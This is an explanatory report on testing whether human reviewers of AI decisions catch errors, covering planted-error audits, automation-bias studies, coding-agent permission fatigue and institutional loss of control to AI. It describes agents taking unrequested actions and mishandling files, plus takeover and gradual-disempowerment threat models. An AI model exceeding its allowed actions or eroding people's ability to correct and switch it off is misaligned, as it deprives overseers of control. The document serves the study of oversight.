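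Slower approval can also lead to deaths if a real threat escapes, but the risk depends on the type of attack. Reviewing 1,000 planned targets for 15 minutes each takes 250 hours, or five hours each for 50 approvers. That delay is acceptable for buildings that will still be there tomorrow. An incoming missile leaves no time for such a review, so people have to exercise their judgement by setting limits beforehand. A sensible extension would therefore start with planned strikes on buildings and on people at home. Armies would also have to test whether their reviewers catch more of the software's mistakes than they introduce themselves.

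## Measuring whether the human reviewer changes anything

Extra time for review helps little unless reviewers use it to catch mistakes. An office can measure this more easily than an army can, because it can repeat the test every month at little risk. Suppose the housing office's software recommends 300 refusals in a month and the officers override six, an override rate of 2%. The table lists four ways the office can find out what the officers contribute, from weakest to strongest.

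| Measure | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Time per case | That nobody could have read the file | That an officer who had the file open thought about it |
| Override rate | That officers sometimes depart from the score | Whether they depart from it in the right cases |
| Catch rate on planted errors | What share of known mistakes officers stop | How many real mistakes the software makes |
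| Comparison with judgements made before officers see the score | How far the score moves officers, and how far officers move the outcome | Who was right, unless someone checks the disagreements |

### Seconds per case

A very short review time can prove that no review took place. In an extreme example, records described by ProPublica show that a medical director at the insurer Cigna rejected 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022. Someone who did nothing else for 340 working hours would have had about ten seconds for each claim. At the reported average of 1.2 seconds, all of them would have taken about 40 hours. Cigna sent its medical directors monthly scorecards of how many such claims they had cleared, so it already had the data to see that these reviews were too short. The company called it "incorrect" to say that its doctors rejected claims without examining them, but didn't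 explain the figures.

Longer times are harder to interpret. ProPublica's follow-up, reposted by the doctors' group PNHP, reports that Cigna's dashboards in early 2022 listed four minutes for a prior authorisation, the approval an insurer requires before expensive treatment. One interviewee recalled medical directors complaining that they couldn't do the cases properly in that time. Four minutes may be plenty for a routine request but far too little for a complicated one, so a checker first needs to time a few careful reviews of the same kind of case.

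The checker should also look at the spread of review times as well as the average. If officers spend ten seconds on 200 of the 300 files and just under 15 minutes on the other 100, the average is five minutes, which seems adequate. Heavy caseloads make this pattern likely. Ben Green, who studies oversight of government algorithms, says reviewers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to get through (Hindi 2025, in *Green*).

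### What a 2% override rate means

An override rate combines how often the software is wrong (w), what share of its mistakes the officers catch (c), and how often they overturn a correct recommendation (a).

override rate = w·c + (1 − w)·a

The six overrides in 300 cases don't alone show how well the officers catch the software's mistakes. If the software is wrong in 2% of cases and the officers catch every mistake, they override six recommendations and nobody is wrongly refused. If the software is wrong in 20% of cases and the officers catch a tenth of the mistakes, they also override six, but 54 people are wrongly refused.

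The housing office should calculate the override rate separately for each score band and each officer, because an overall rate would hide differences in how carefully officers review cases. The ICO found that employers using automated recruitment often reviewed applicants unevenly. A hiring manager might weigh up a successful candidate's answers and score but reject low-scoring candidates with a click. The office should also have someone read the six overridden files, which would take about 90 minutes at 15 minutes each. If most of the overrides only corrected obvious typing errors, the officers may be checking the paperwork without judging anyone's need.

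How often users reject what a coding agent proposes depends heavily on what they are asked to approve. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. Since most commands are routine and safe, a 3% rejection rate doesn't by itself prove carelessness. The much higher rate for plans shows that users are willing to object when they have something substantial to consider.

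Appeals are no substitute for these measures. ProPublica reports that Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal a denial from its batch system. If the housing office's applicants appealed at the same rate, 54 wrong refusals would produce about three appeals. One patient who kept contesting the denial of a $350 blood test won only when an outside doctor reviewed the file, seven months after the test.

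### Planting errors

The office can measure the catch rate directly by giving officers files for which the right answer is already known. It prepares 50 test files that look like ordinary applications, each recommending a refusal that experienced staff agree is wrong. The applicants are invented, and the system stops the decisions before any letter goes out or anyone's place on the waiting list changes.

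Suppose the officers catch ten of the 50, or 20%. With so few files, the 95% confidence interval for the true catch rate is 11% to 33%. If 5% of the month's 300 real recommendations are wrong, officers with a 20% catch rate would catch about three of the 15 mistakes and let about 12 wrong refusals stand. Since the officers overrode six recommendations, the other three overrides must have reversed correct refusals.

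The office has to estimate the 5% error rate another way. It could have experienced staff decide a random sample of real files again without seeing the score. If they found ten wrong recommendations among 200, the true error rate could be between about 3% and 9%. Between 7 and 22 wrong refusals would then stand each month, even if the catch rate were exactly 20%. This range is wide, but it is much more informative than a 2% override rate.

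The officers might also raise their catch rate by rejecting every recommendation. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) therefore treats monitoring as a signal detection task, where an operator has to notice real signals without reacting to noise. The office also needs test files with correct recommendations, so that it can report both how many mistakes officers catch and how many correct recommendations they reject.

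Several details affect the result:

- **How common the errors are.** If all 50 files went out in one month, one file in seven would be a test, and officers would soon expect mistakes. Ten a month for five months is more realistic.
- **Which errors the office plants.** They should resemble the software's real mistakes, such as a gap in someone's address history that the letter explains.
- **When the files arrive.** Some should come late in a long session.
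- **What officers know.** They should know that tests happen but not which files are tests. If the office punishes individuals for missed errors, officers may start overriding correct recommendations to protect themselves.

The largest recent test of this kind used coding agents. Anthropic had an outside company hire 1,053 paid testers, who knew that they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission request contained a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. This makes it less likely that real users approve 97% of requests only because the requests are safe, although the testers weren't protecting their own projects and may have cared less. Anthropic used the result to argue for its own automated alternative.

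People did better in a smaller experiment. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested, and people who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these. They had good reason to stay alert, because they had few actions to review and more than a third deserved a refusal. The catch rate also depended heavily on the kind of mistake. Most people let the agent make an unrequested call to the airport, but only about a fifth let it announce publicly that the user was travelling. An office that tested its reviewers by planting only blatant errors would therefore overestimate how many errors they catch.

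The British regulator, the ICO, already recommends some of this. The *Human review* section of its audit guidance tells organisations to log overrides with reasons and give reviewers manageable caseloads. It also suggests "mystery shopping" exercises to test whether reviewers' input is meaningful, but it doesn't set a minimum catch rate for reviewers.

### Judging a file before seeing the score

Planted errors test only the mistakes that somebody thought to plant. For ordinary files, the office can have officers record a decision first, then see the score, then make a final decision. The switch rate is the share of disagreements in which the officer moves to the system's answer:

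switch rate = times the officer moves to the system's answer / times the officer's first judgement differs from it

Suppose officers do this for 100 files, disagree with the software on 20, and switch to its answer on 16 of those. The switch rate is 80%. If it were 100%, the officers' own judgement would never affect the outcome, however long they spent on it.

A high switch rate isn't always a fault, because the software may have noticed something the officer missed. Suppose experienced staff then examine the 20 disagreements and find that the software was right on 12 and the officer on eight. The officers switched in 11 of the 12 and in five of the eight. That leaves six wrong decisions, one where the officer should have switched and five where the officer shouldn't have. The officers alone would have been wrong on 12 and the software alone on eight, so the officers improved on the software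 even though they switched often.

A checker can't tell whether an AI system helped reviewers just from how often they switched their answers. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered dermatology questions and then saw an AI system's answer with its sources. In 219 cases, the physician and the AI disagreed and one of them was right. The physicians gave up their own answer in about 127 of these cases (58%), and were right to do so in 110. But in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts who estimated the share of tumour cells in samples switched 67 times in 560 assessments, correcting 29 mistakes and introducing 38.

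The method has two weaknesses. Officers who know a score is coming may rush their first judgement, or defend it later because they have committed to it. To check for this, the office can hide the score completely on a random share of files and compare the refusal rate on those files with the rate on files where officers saw the score.

### What happens when the advice is wrong

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021, last revised 2022) surveyed 40 such policies and concluded that the evidence suggested people couldn't do the oversight the policies relied on. Experiments since then have had more varied results, depending on the reviewers' skill and on how the system presents its advice.

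*Augmentation or erosion?* reviews an older study by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all right, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced.

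*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested whether training prevents this. Forty-four doctors in Pakistan, all with 20 hours of training in the use and limits of AI, diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. They could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. Half of the doctors received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. They scored 14.0 percentage points lower than the doctors whose recommendations had no deliberate errors (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the whole loss came from the three altered cases, scores on those cases were about 28 points lower. No group worked without AI, so the trial doesn't show whether these doctors would have done better alone.

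Other studies tested systems that differed widely in accuracy. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) showed 94 radiographers and students X-rays with advice from a system that was right on only 12 of 21 examinations. The system in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), a randomised trial, was much more accurate and erred in 120 of 5,264 observations.

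| Study | Reviewers | Result when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | 27 radiologists | Correct ratings fell from about 80% to between 20% and 46% |
| *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* | 44 trained doctors | Scores 14.0 points lower over all six cases, three of which had wrong advice |
| Chanda and colleagues | 46 physicians | Gave up a right answer in 17 of 48 decisions (35%) |
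| Rainey and colleagues | 94 radiographers and students | The advice brought no gain in accuracy |
| *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* | Pathologists | Adopted the system's error, with harm to accuracy, in 12 of 120 cases (10%) |

These figures use different denominators, so they can't be used to rank the professions. The pathology trial reports a harm rate of 0.2%, which is the 12 cases divided by all 5,264 observations. That rate suits a hospital that wants to know the total harm, but it is low mainly because the system was rarely wrong, and it would rise if the system got worse. To judge the reviewers, a checker should divide by only the cases in which the advice was wrong, which gives 10%.

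Experienced reviewers are usually less likely to follow wrong AI advice, but they still sometimes do. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* points out that junior doctors gain the most from correct AI advice and are also the most easily misled by wrong advice. A housing office that gives new officers the files with "obvious" scores may be giving them the cases where they are least likely to object.

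Time pressure can also make judgements worse in ways that a count of errors doesn't show. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, experts gave up a correct judgement in about 7% of assessments with or without time pressure, but their estimates were further from the truth under pressure.

Green's conclusion now looks too strong for experts who examine one case at a time, since Chanda's physicians kept their correct answers almost two-thirds of the time when given wrong advice. The conclusion still looks about right for people who click through a long series of permission requests.

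### Users who stop approving each step

Experienced users of coding agents often stop approving each action. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and that this rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted more of the agent's turns, where a turn is the work it does between an instruction and its next stop. They interrupted about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users.

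Anthropic concludes that experienced users have changed how they supervise and now step in when something needs attention. The Decoder emphasises that they don't intervene much more often. Both descriptions fit the data, because the interruption rate nearly doubles with experience but 91% of turns still go uninterrupted. We don't know how many of those turns needed an interruption. Users also interrupt for different reasons, most commonly to supply technical context or a correction (32%), but in 17% of cases because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The interruption rate, like an override rate, therefore can't show whether people catch the mistakes that matter. The data come from one company's product in late 2025 and early 2026, and Claude itself classified the reasons.

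Other evidence suggests that much of the change is fatigue. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit or the need to keep working rather than growing trust. In a survey of 16 users for *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only three said they read permission requests carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to get rid of them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. The user's review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the request didn't make clear what the command would do, and an officer who sees a score and a "confirm" button has much the same problem.

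### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Measured effect | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Judge first, then see the AI's answer | Scores of 82%, compared with 85% when the AI went first; the difference could be chance | About one to one and a half minutes more per case |
| Fewer requests, through rules the user sets in advance | Requests fell from 18 to 10.9, but people blocked 20 points less overreach | Setting the rules used up much of the time saved |
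| An automated check in place of most requests | Blocked 89% of dangerous commands, compared with 13.6% for people | Someone has to build, run and test the check |
| Sources shown beside the advice | Doctors who thought the sources supported the advice took more right advice and resisted less wrong advice | Time to read the sources |
| A warning light for doubtful advice | Scores rose by 7.6 points | Three more AI models have to rate each answer |

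Having reviewers judge a case before they see the AI's opinion is an unproven remedy for automation bias. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 American clinicians written cases. Clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%, those who gave their own opinion first scored 82%, and those without AI scored 75%. The trial was too small to reliably detect the three-point difference between the first two groups. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the AI-first group did significantly better, by 8.9 points. When clinicians answered first, the AI saw their answer before giving its own, and their answer influenced it. It included all three of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of the cases checked, compared with 3% when it went first. A housing office that has officers judge first must therefore finalise the software's score before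 the software receives their judgement.

Judging first is still useful as a measurement because it is the only way to calculate a switch rate, but the office doesn't need it for every file. Everett and colleagues found that it took participants who followed the instructions an extra 92 seconds per case. At that rate, a sample of 50 files a month would take an extra 77 minutes.

Reducing the number of approval requests works only if something else catches problems in the actions people no longer review. In Yan's experiment, users could set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of action. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules, then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites an Anthropic figure that confining the agent to a sandbox, a sealed-off part of the computer, cut requests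 by 84%. That reduces fatigue, but the protection then depends on the sandbox being set up correctly.

Anthropic's automated check, by contrast, blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands in its test. The human testers stopped only six that the check would have allowed, so using both would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. The test's figures don't include how many safe commands the check would have blocked. Anthropic began making the check the default in August 2026. In Yan's test, a different automated check sent all seven excessive actions to users for approval, but users blocked only 53.9% of them, slightly fewer than when they were asked to approve every action.

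Showing reviewers reasons can make them more likely to accept wrong advice. Chanda's physicians kept their own right answer in 23 of 25 decisions when they thought that none of the sources supported a wrong answer, but in only eight of 23 when they thought that at least one did. The physicians formed these opinions themselves, so the comparison doesn't prove that the sources caused the difference. It is consistent with the antidepressant experiment that the EDPS cites, and *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. None of these experiments measured whether making officers write their own reasons improves decisions.

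The warning light has the best direct evidence. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors with AI training assessed six cases, three with deliberately wrong recommendations. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on ratings by three other models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the rest, though the true effect could be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points. The light can only help if the other models don't make the same mistakes as ChatGPT. A plain warning is even easier to add. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, an experiment with 175 students, a warning reduced how much of an AI's bias people picked up.

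Adding a second human reviewer takes the most time of any option. If two officers each catch 20% of mistakes independently, they catch 36% between them, or about 5.4 of the month's 15 mistakes instead of three. Rereading all 300 files at 15 minutes each would take 75 hours, or about 31 hours for each extra mistake caught. Two officers who see the same misleading score will probably miss many of the same mistakes, so the gain would be smaller. The second officer should therefore not see the score or the first officer's decision, and should read only the files where a mistake is most likely or would do the most harm.

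The housing office could sensibly start by having a separate check flag doubtful refusals, and having officers spend their time on those. If it flagged 30 of the 300 files, an extra half hour on each would take 15 hours. The office should then test this by planting another 50 errors, because a remedy that worked for doctors may fail with housing files. An increase from ten errors caught to 15 could easily be chance, but an increase to 20 probably wouldn't be.

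## When a whole institution's decisions have passed to AI systems

A council could lose control of its services as a whole even if the officers in its housing office catch most planted errors. Suppose the council hands the casework of 12 services to AI systems, one service at a time. Running any one of them by hand would take ten trained staff, and the council keeps 15 in reserve. It could take back any single service quickly, so each handover looks sensible and easy to reverse, and a checker who inspected the services one by one would pass all 12. But taking back all 12 would require 120 trained people. If training someone takes six months, the council could not restore all the services sooner than that, however much it spent.

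### How people could lose influence gradually

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that whole societies could lose control in this way, even if no AI system ever tries to seize power. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, states and cultures broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees this.
2. People keep these systems on their side partly through deliberate choices, such as voting and shopping, and partly because the systems can't run without human work and thought.
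3. As AI replaces that work, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. These systems already reward some things that harm people, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. The damage spreads. For example, companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the money on influencing laws and public opinion.
6. People may end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and eventually unable to meet basic needs.

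The third step matters most. Labour has earned about 60% of American national income for over a century, so governments have needed productive citizens to tax. They have also needed soldiers and police officers, who can refuse orders. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies and had automated security forces would need its citizens much less. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to states that live on oil revenue and can ignore their people. The comparison has limits, since Norway was a democracy before it found oil and remained one. A government that no longer depended on its citizens would have one less reason to govern well, but other reasons may remain.

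Competition keeps the process going, because a company that insists on close human oversight may lose business to one that doesn't. Obvious remedies can move the problem elsewhere. For example, if the state taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, people come to rely on the state for income while the state no longer needs them.

### Owners, kings and off-switches

If AI did all the work, people could still own the companies. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the argument, predicts that income would flow to human owners of capital and that governments could tax whatever AI systems earned. A few people would then hold extreme power, but humanity as a whole would not have lost it. The notes include a guess that AI doing what its developers intend but everyone still losing power is a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused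 by AI with the wrong goals. This is a reasonable objection to the sixth step, but most citizens would have lost their influence either way.

Kulveit replies in *Also very rough response* that formal power can become nominal. The British tax authority still collects revenue in the king's name, though the king has almost no say in how the government spends it. Another participant objects that kings didn't lose their power quietly, since Charles I was executed and James II was deposed. The history supports Kulveit's claim that a title can outlast the power behind it, but not the idea that this usually happens unnoticed.

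The notes also argue that handing decisions to AI could be good, because people are often selfish and incompetent. Kulveit asks whose aims the AI would serve. If a government's AI served the institution, officials might only rubber-stamp its decisions. If it served the president personally, a republic would move towards dictatorship.

A slow problem also leaves time to respond. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios include feedback that makes the problem worse but leave out feedback that slows it, such as organised resistance. That criticism is fair, but resistance needs leverage. A strike works because the employer needs the workers, so people would do better to resist before AI replaces them.

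Even a reliable off-switch might not help later on. In *The many paths to permanent disempowerment even with shutdownable AIs*, GideonF (2025) assumes that developers know how to build AI systems that accept being shut down, though not that they always build them that way, and still finds ways for people to lose control permanently. Shutting the systems down could stop services that people need to live, or an organisation that shut its systems down could lose out to rivals that kept theirs running.

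### Delegation is much older than AI

Legislatures, company boards and patients have always handed decisions to others. A parliament passes a law on benefits, and officials decide millions of claims. A board hires a chief executive, and a patient agrees to an operation but leaves the details to the surgeon. The parliament can still amend the law, the board can dismiss the executive, and the patient can refuse treatment. By the same reasoning, a council that lets software decide every housing case keeps its authority as long as it can change the rules or end the arrangement.

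*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that people routinely delegate decisions while keeping ways to change goals, rules and authority. It counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost their influence and have no realistic way to regain it. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI models, similarly distinguishes disempowerment from deference, such as a child's deference to a parent.

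Institutions also escaped control long before AI. In a comment on GideonF's post, David Manheim points out that even a majority of citizens in a democracy can't reliably get a particular data centre switched off. David Krueger, replying to Manheim, sees the danger more as a continuation of older trends. He says that David Duvenaud, one of his co-authors on *Gradual Disempowerment*, would stress the change that comes once people are redundant.

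Redundancy is more likely to be a real difference between relying on people and relying on AI. A board can dismiss its chief executive because someone else could do the job. A patient who doubts one surgeon can ask another who trained elsewhere. Officials can refuse an unlawful order, resign or talk to a journalist. If AI took over an entire profession, fewer people would learn the work, and rival products built on the same model might make the same mistakes. A council would still have the right to dismiss the system, but it would have nobody to replace it. Skills have died out before, but AI could cause this in many professions at once.

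### Five tests for an institution

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. It lists four requirements: choosing and revising goals; a working cycle of observing, deciding and acting; enough capacity to deal with obstacles; and parts whose goals fit those of the whole. The tests below assess similar requirements using things a checker can observe at the council.

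| Question | How to check | What counts as failing |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the goals? | Find out who proposed the current targets, then change one and rerun old cases | Councillors adopted the system's or supplier's targets without considering others, or the change makes no difference to results |
| Do refusals take effect? | Follow up every proposal that councillors rejected in the past year | A rejected proposal went ahead anyway, or kept coming back until someone approved it |
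| Could the council run without the system for a month? | Staff do the essential work of all 12 services at once without seeing the system's output | Payments or urgent cases miss their deadlines |
| Can anyone still judge the output? | People who don't use the system assess a random sample from the original evidence | Nobody can, or only another AI system that nobody can check |
| Who can switch it off? | Read the contract, identify the people with the power, and have them stop the system in a drill | Only the supplier can, or the harm would be so great that nobody would dare |

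A month is long enough for wages, rents and benefits to fall due. If the housing office's 10,000 applications arrived evenly over a year, it would receive about 833 in a month. Reading them at 15 minutes each would take 208 hours, which is the work of about one and a half officers at 140 hours each. The housing office might therefore pass if tested alone, but the whole council, with 15 reserve staff for 12 services, would fail. The system should keep running in the background during the exercise so that the council can step in before a missed payment harms anyone.

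Failing the month-long test doesn't by itself show that authority has passed to the system. A hospital can't run for a month without electricity either, but its staff still decide which patients to treat. The council has lost its final authority if it also can't change the goals or enforce a refusal. If it can still do both but fails the other three tests, it has authority now but can't count on keeping it.

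Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring, among other things, the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI. This would show how much companies had delegated, but not whether they could reverse it. A company that delegated 90% of its decisions but kept people trained to take them back could be safer than one that delegated 30% and kept no such people.

### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as minister for public procurement. Diella had started as a virtual assistant on the government's services website. Reporter.gr's *Ράμα* reports that Rama said Diella would manage and award all public tenders, and that the government gave no details of human oversight. MIR Online's *Transparent, Incorruptible—and Unaccountable?* reports that the opposition called the appointment unconstitutional and that procurement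 was never going to be left to Diella alone.

Diella's role in practice looks much smaller than its title. In an undated government announcement, the Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, the economy minister hopes to bring AI into procurement by the following autumn. 24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* reports that Diella later presented a new centralised procurement model in a video message. At the same presentation, Rama announced a second AI system, Gjoni, for a range of procurement processes. Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created* quotes him as saying that, contrary to the first statements, anyone with concerns would be able to check the process manually.

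None of these accounts identifies a tender that Diella decided. The case is therefore weak evidence that a state has handed a ministry over to AI, and better evidence that we can learn little from a title about who decides. Manual checks could help Albania pass the test on judging output if the people doing them can see the bids and the criteria.

The people around an AI system can be corrupt even when the system is promoted as incorruptible, as Rama promoted Diella. ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the agency that developed Diella was under investigation for alleged bid-rigging. The investigation doesn't show that anyone tampered with Diella. But someone who writes a system's criteria could favour one bidder without interfering in any individual award, so a checker should first find out who sets the system's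 goals.

### What official reports call loss of control

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, when regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The previous year's edition, quoted in *Signals in the Noise* (2026), referred to "no clear path to regaining control". The newer wording explicitly includes cases where people could regain control only at great cost, which is close to what the month-long test is meant to detect.

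However, the 2026 report concentrates on active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine oversight, and sets aside passive loss, in which people rely on AI too heavily. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) attributes passive loss to competition and strong trust in AI's decisions but, like that report, studies only the active kind. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes both. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, has a narrower definition, which *Signals in the Noise* also quotes. Under this definition, control is lost only when a system departs so far from its authorised limits that its operator can't prevent unwanted outcomes or return it to a safe state.

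The table applies these definitions to a council that can no longer judge its AI systems' output or take back the work, even though the systems follow all their instructions.

| Definition | Has the council lost control? |
|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Probably not, because the supplier may still control the systems, and the report doesn't analyse passive loss |
| *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* | Yes, if the systems are outside human control and nobody has a clear way to regain it |
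| Institute for Security and Technology | No, because the systems have stayed within their authorised limits |
| Chin and colleagues | Yes, if the council can't set new goals or reliably achieve them |

A council could therefore truthfully report no loss of control under one definition while failing most of the five tests. To interpret such a report, readers need to know which definition the council used.

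### The dispute of November 2026

In November 2026 leaders of AI companies argued publicly over whether people should keep this kind of control. On 25 November Axios reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI. According to Yeni Şafak's summary of the report, *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI*, these employees preferred a safe handover to a fight to keep control. Anthropic disputed this portrayal. A spokesperson said its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had consistently supported human supervision and that the company trains Claude to preserve human control.

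Executives at two of Anthropic's rivals had already argued for human control without naming the company. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that offering a cure for cancer in exchange for people's "agency and control and voice" would be "a terrible sales pitch".

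Amodei responded on 26 November that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* quotes his post at length. He wrote that societies should never give up self-determination for efficiency, and that "turning over governance to AI is a terrible idea". He distinguished AI that governs from AI that does a particular task, such as driving a car or designing a drug, and wrote that the Axios article had confused the two.

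The Straits Times cites two of Amodei's earlier remarks. In February he spoke in favour of letting AI take over where lives or safety are at stake, which fits his distinction if he meant particular tasks. In late 2024 he predicted that AI systems "will be the leaders" and would order people around. That goes well beyond doing tasks, but predicting this doesn't mean he endorsed it.

Amodei's distinction works for a single task, but a society could hand over thousands of tasks for good reasons and then find that it couldn't take them back. Wang's and Altman's statements don't explain how anyone would notice this either. Anthropic would be a good place to apply the tests because, according to its stock market filing, Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to its codebase in September. That figure doesn't show that Claude decides what the company builds. A checker would need to find out whether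 Anthropic's engineers could maintain the code for a month without Claude and still tell when Claude's code was wrong.
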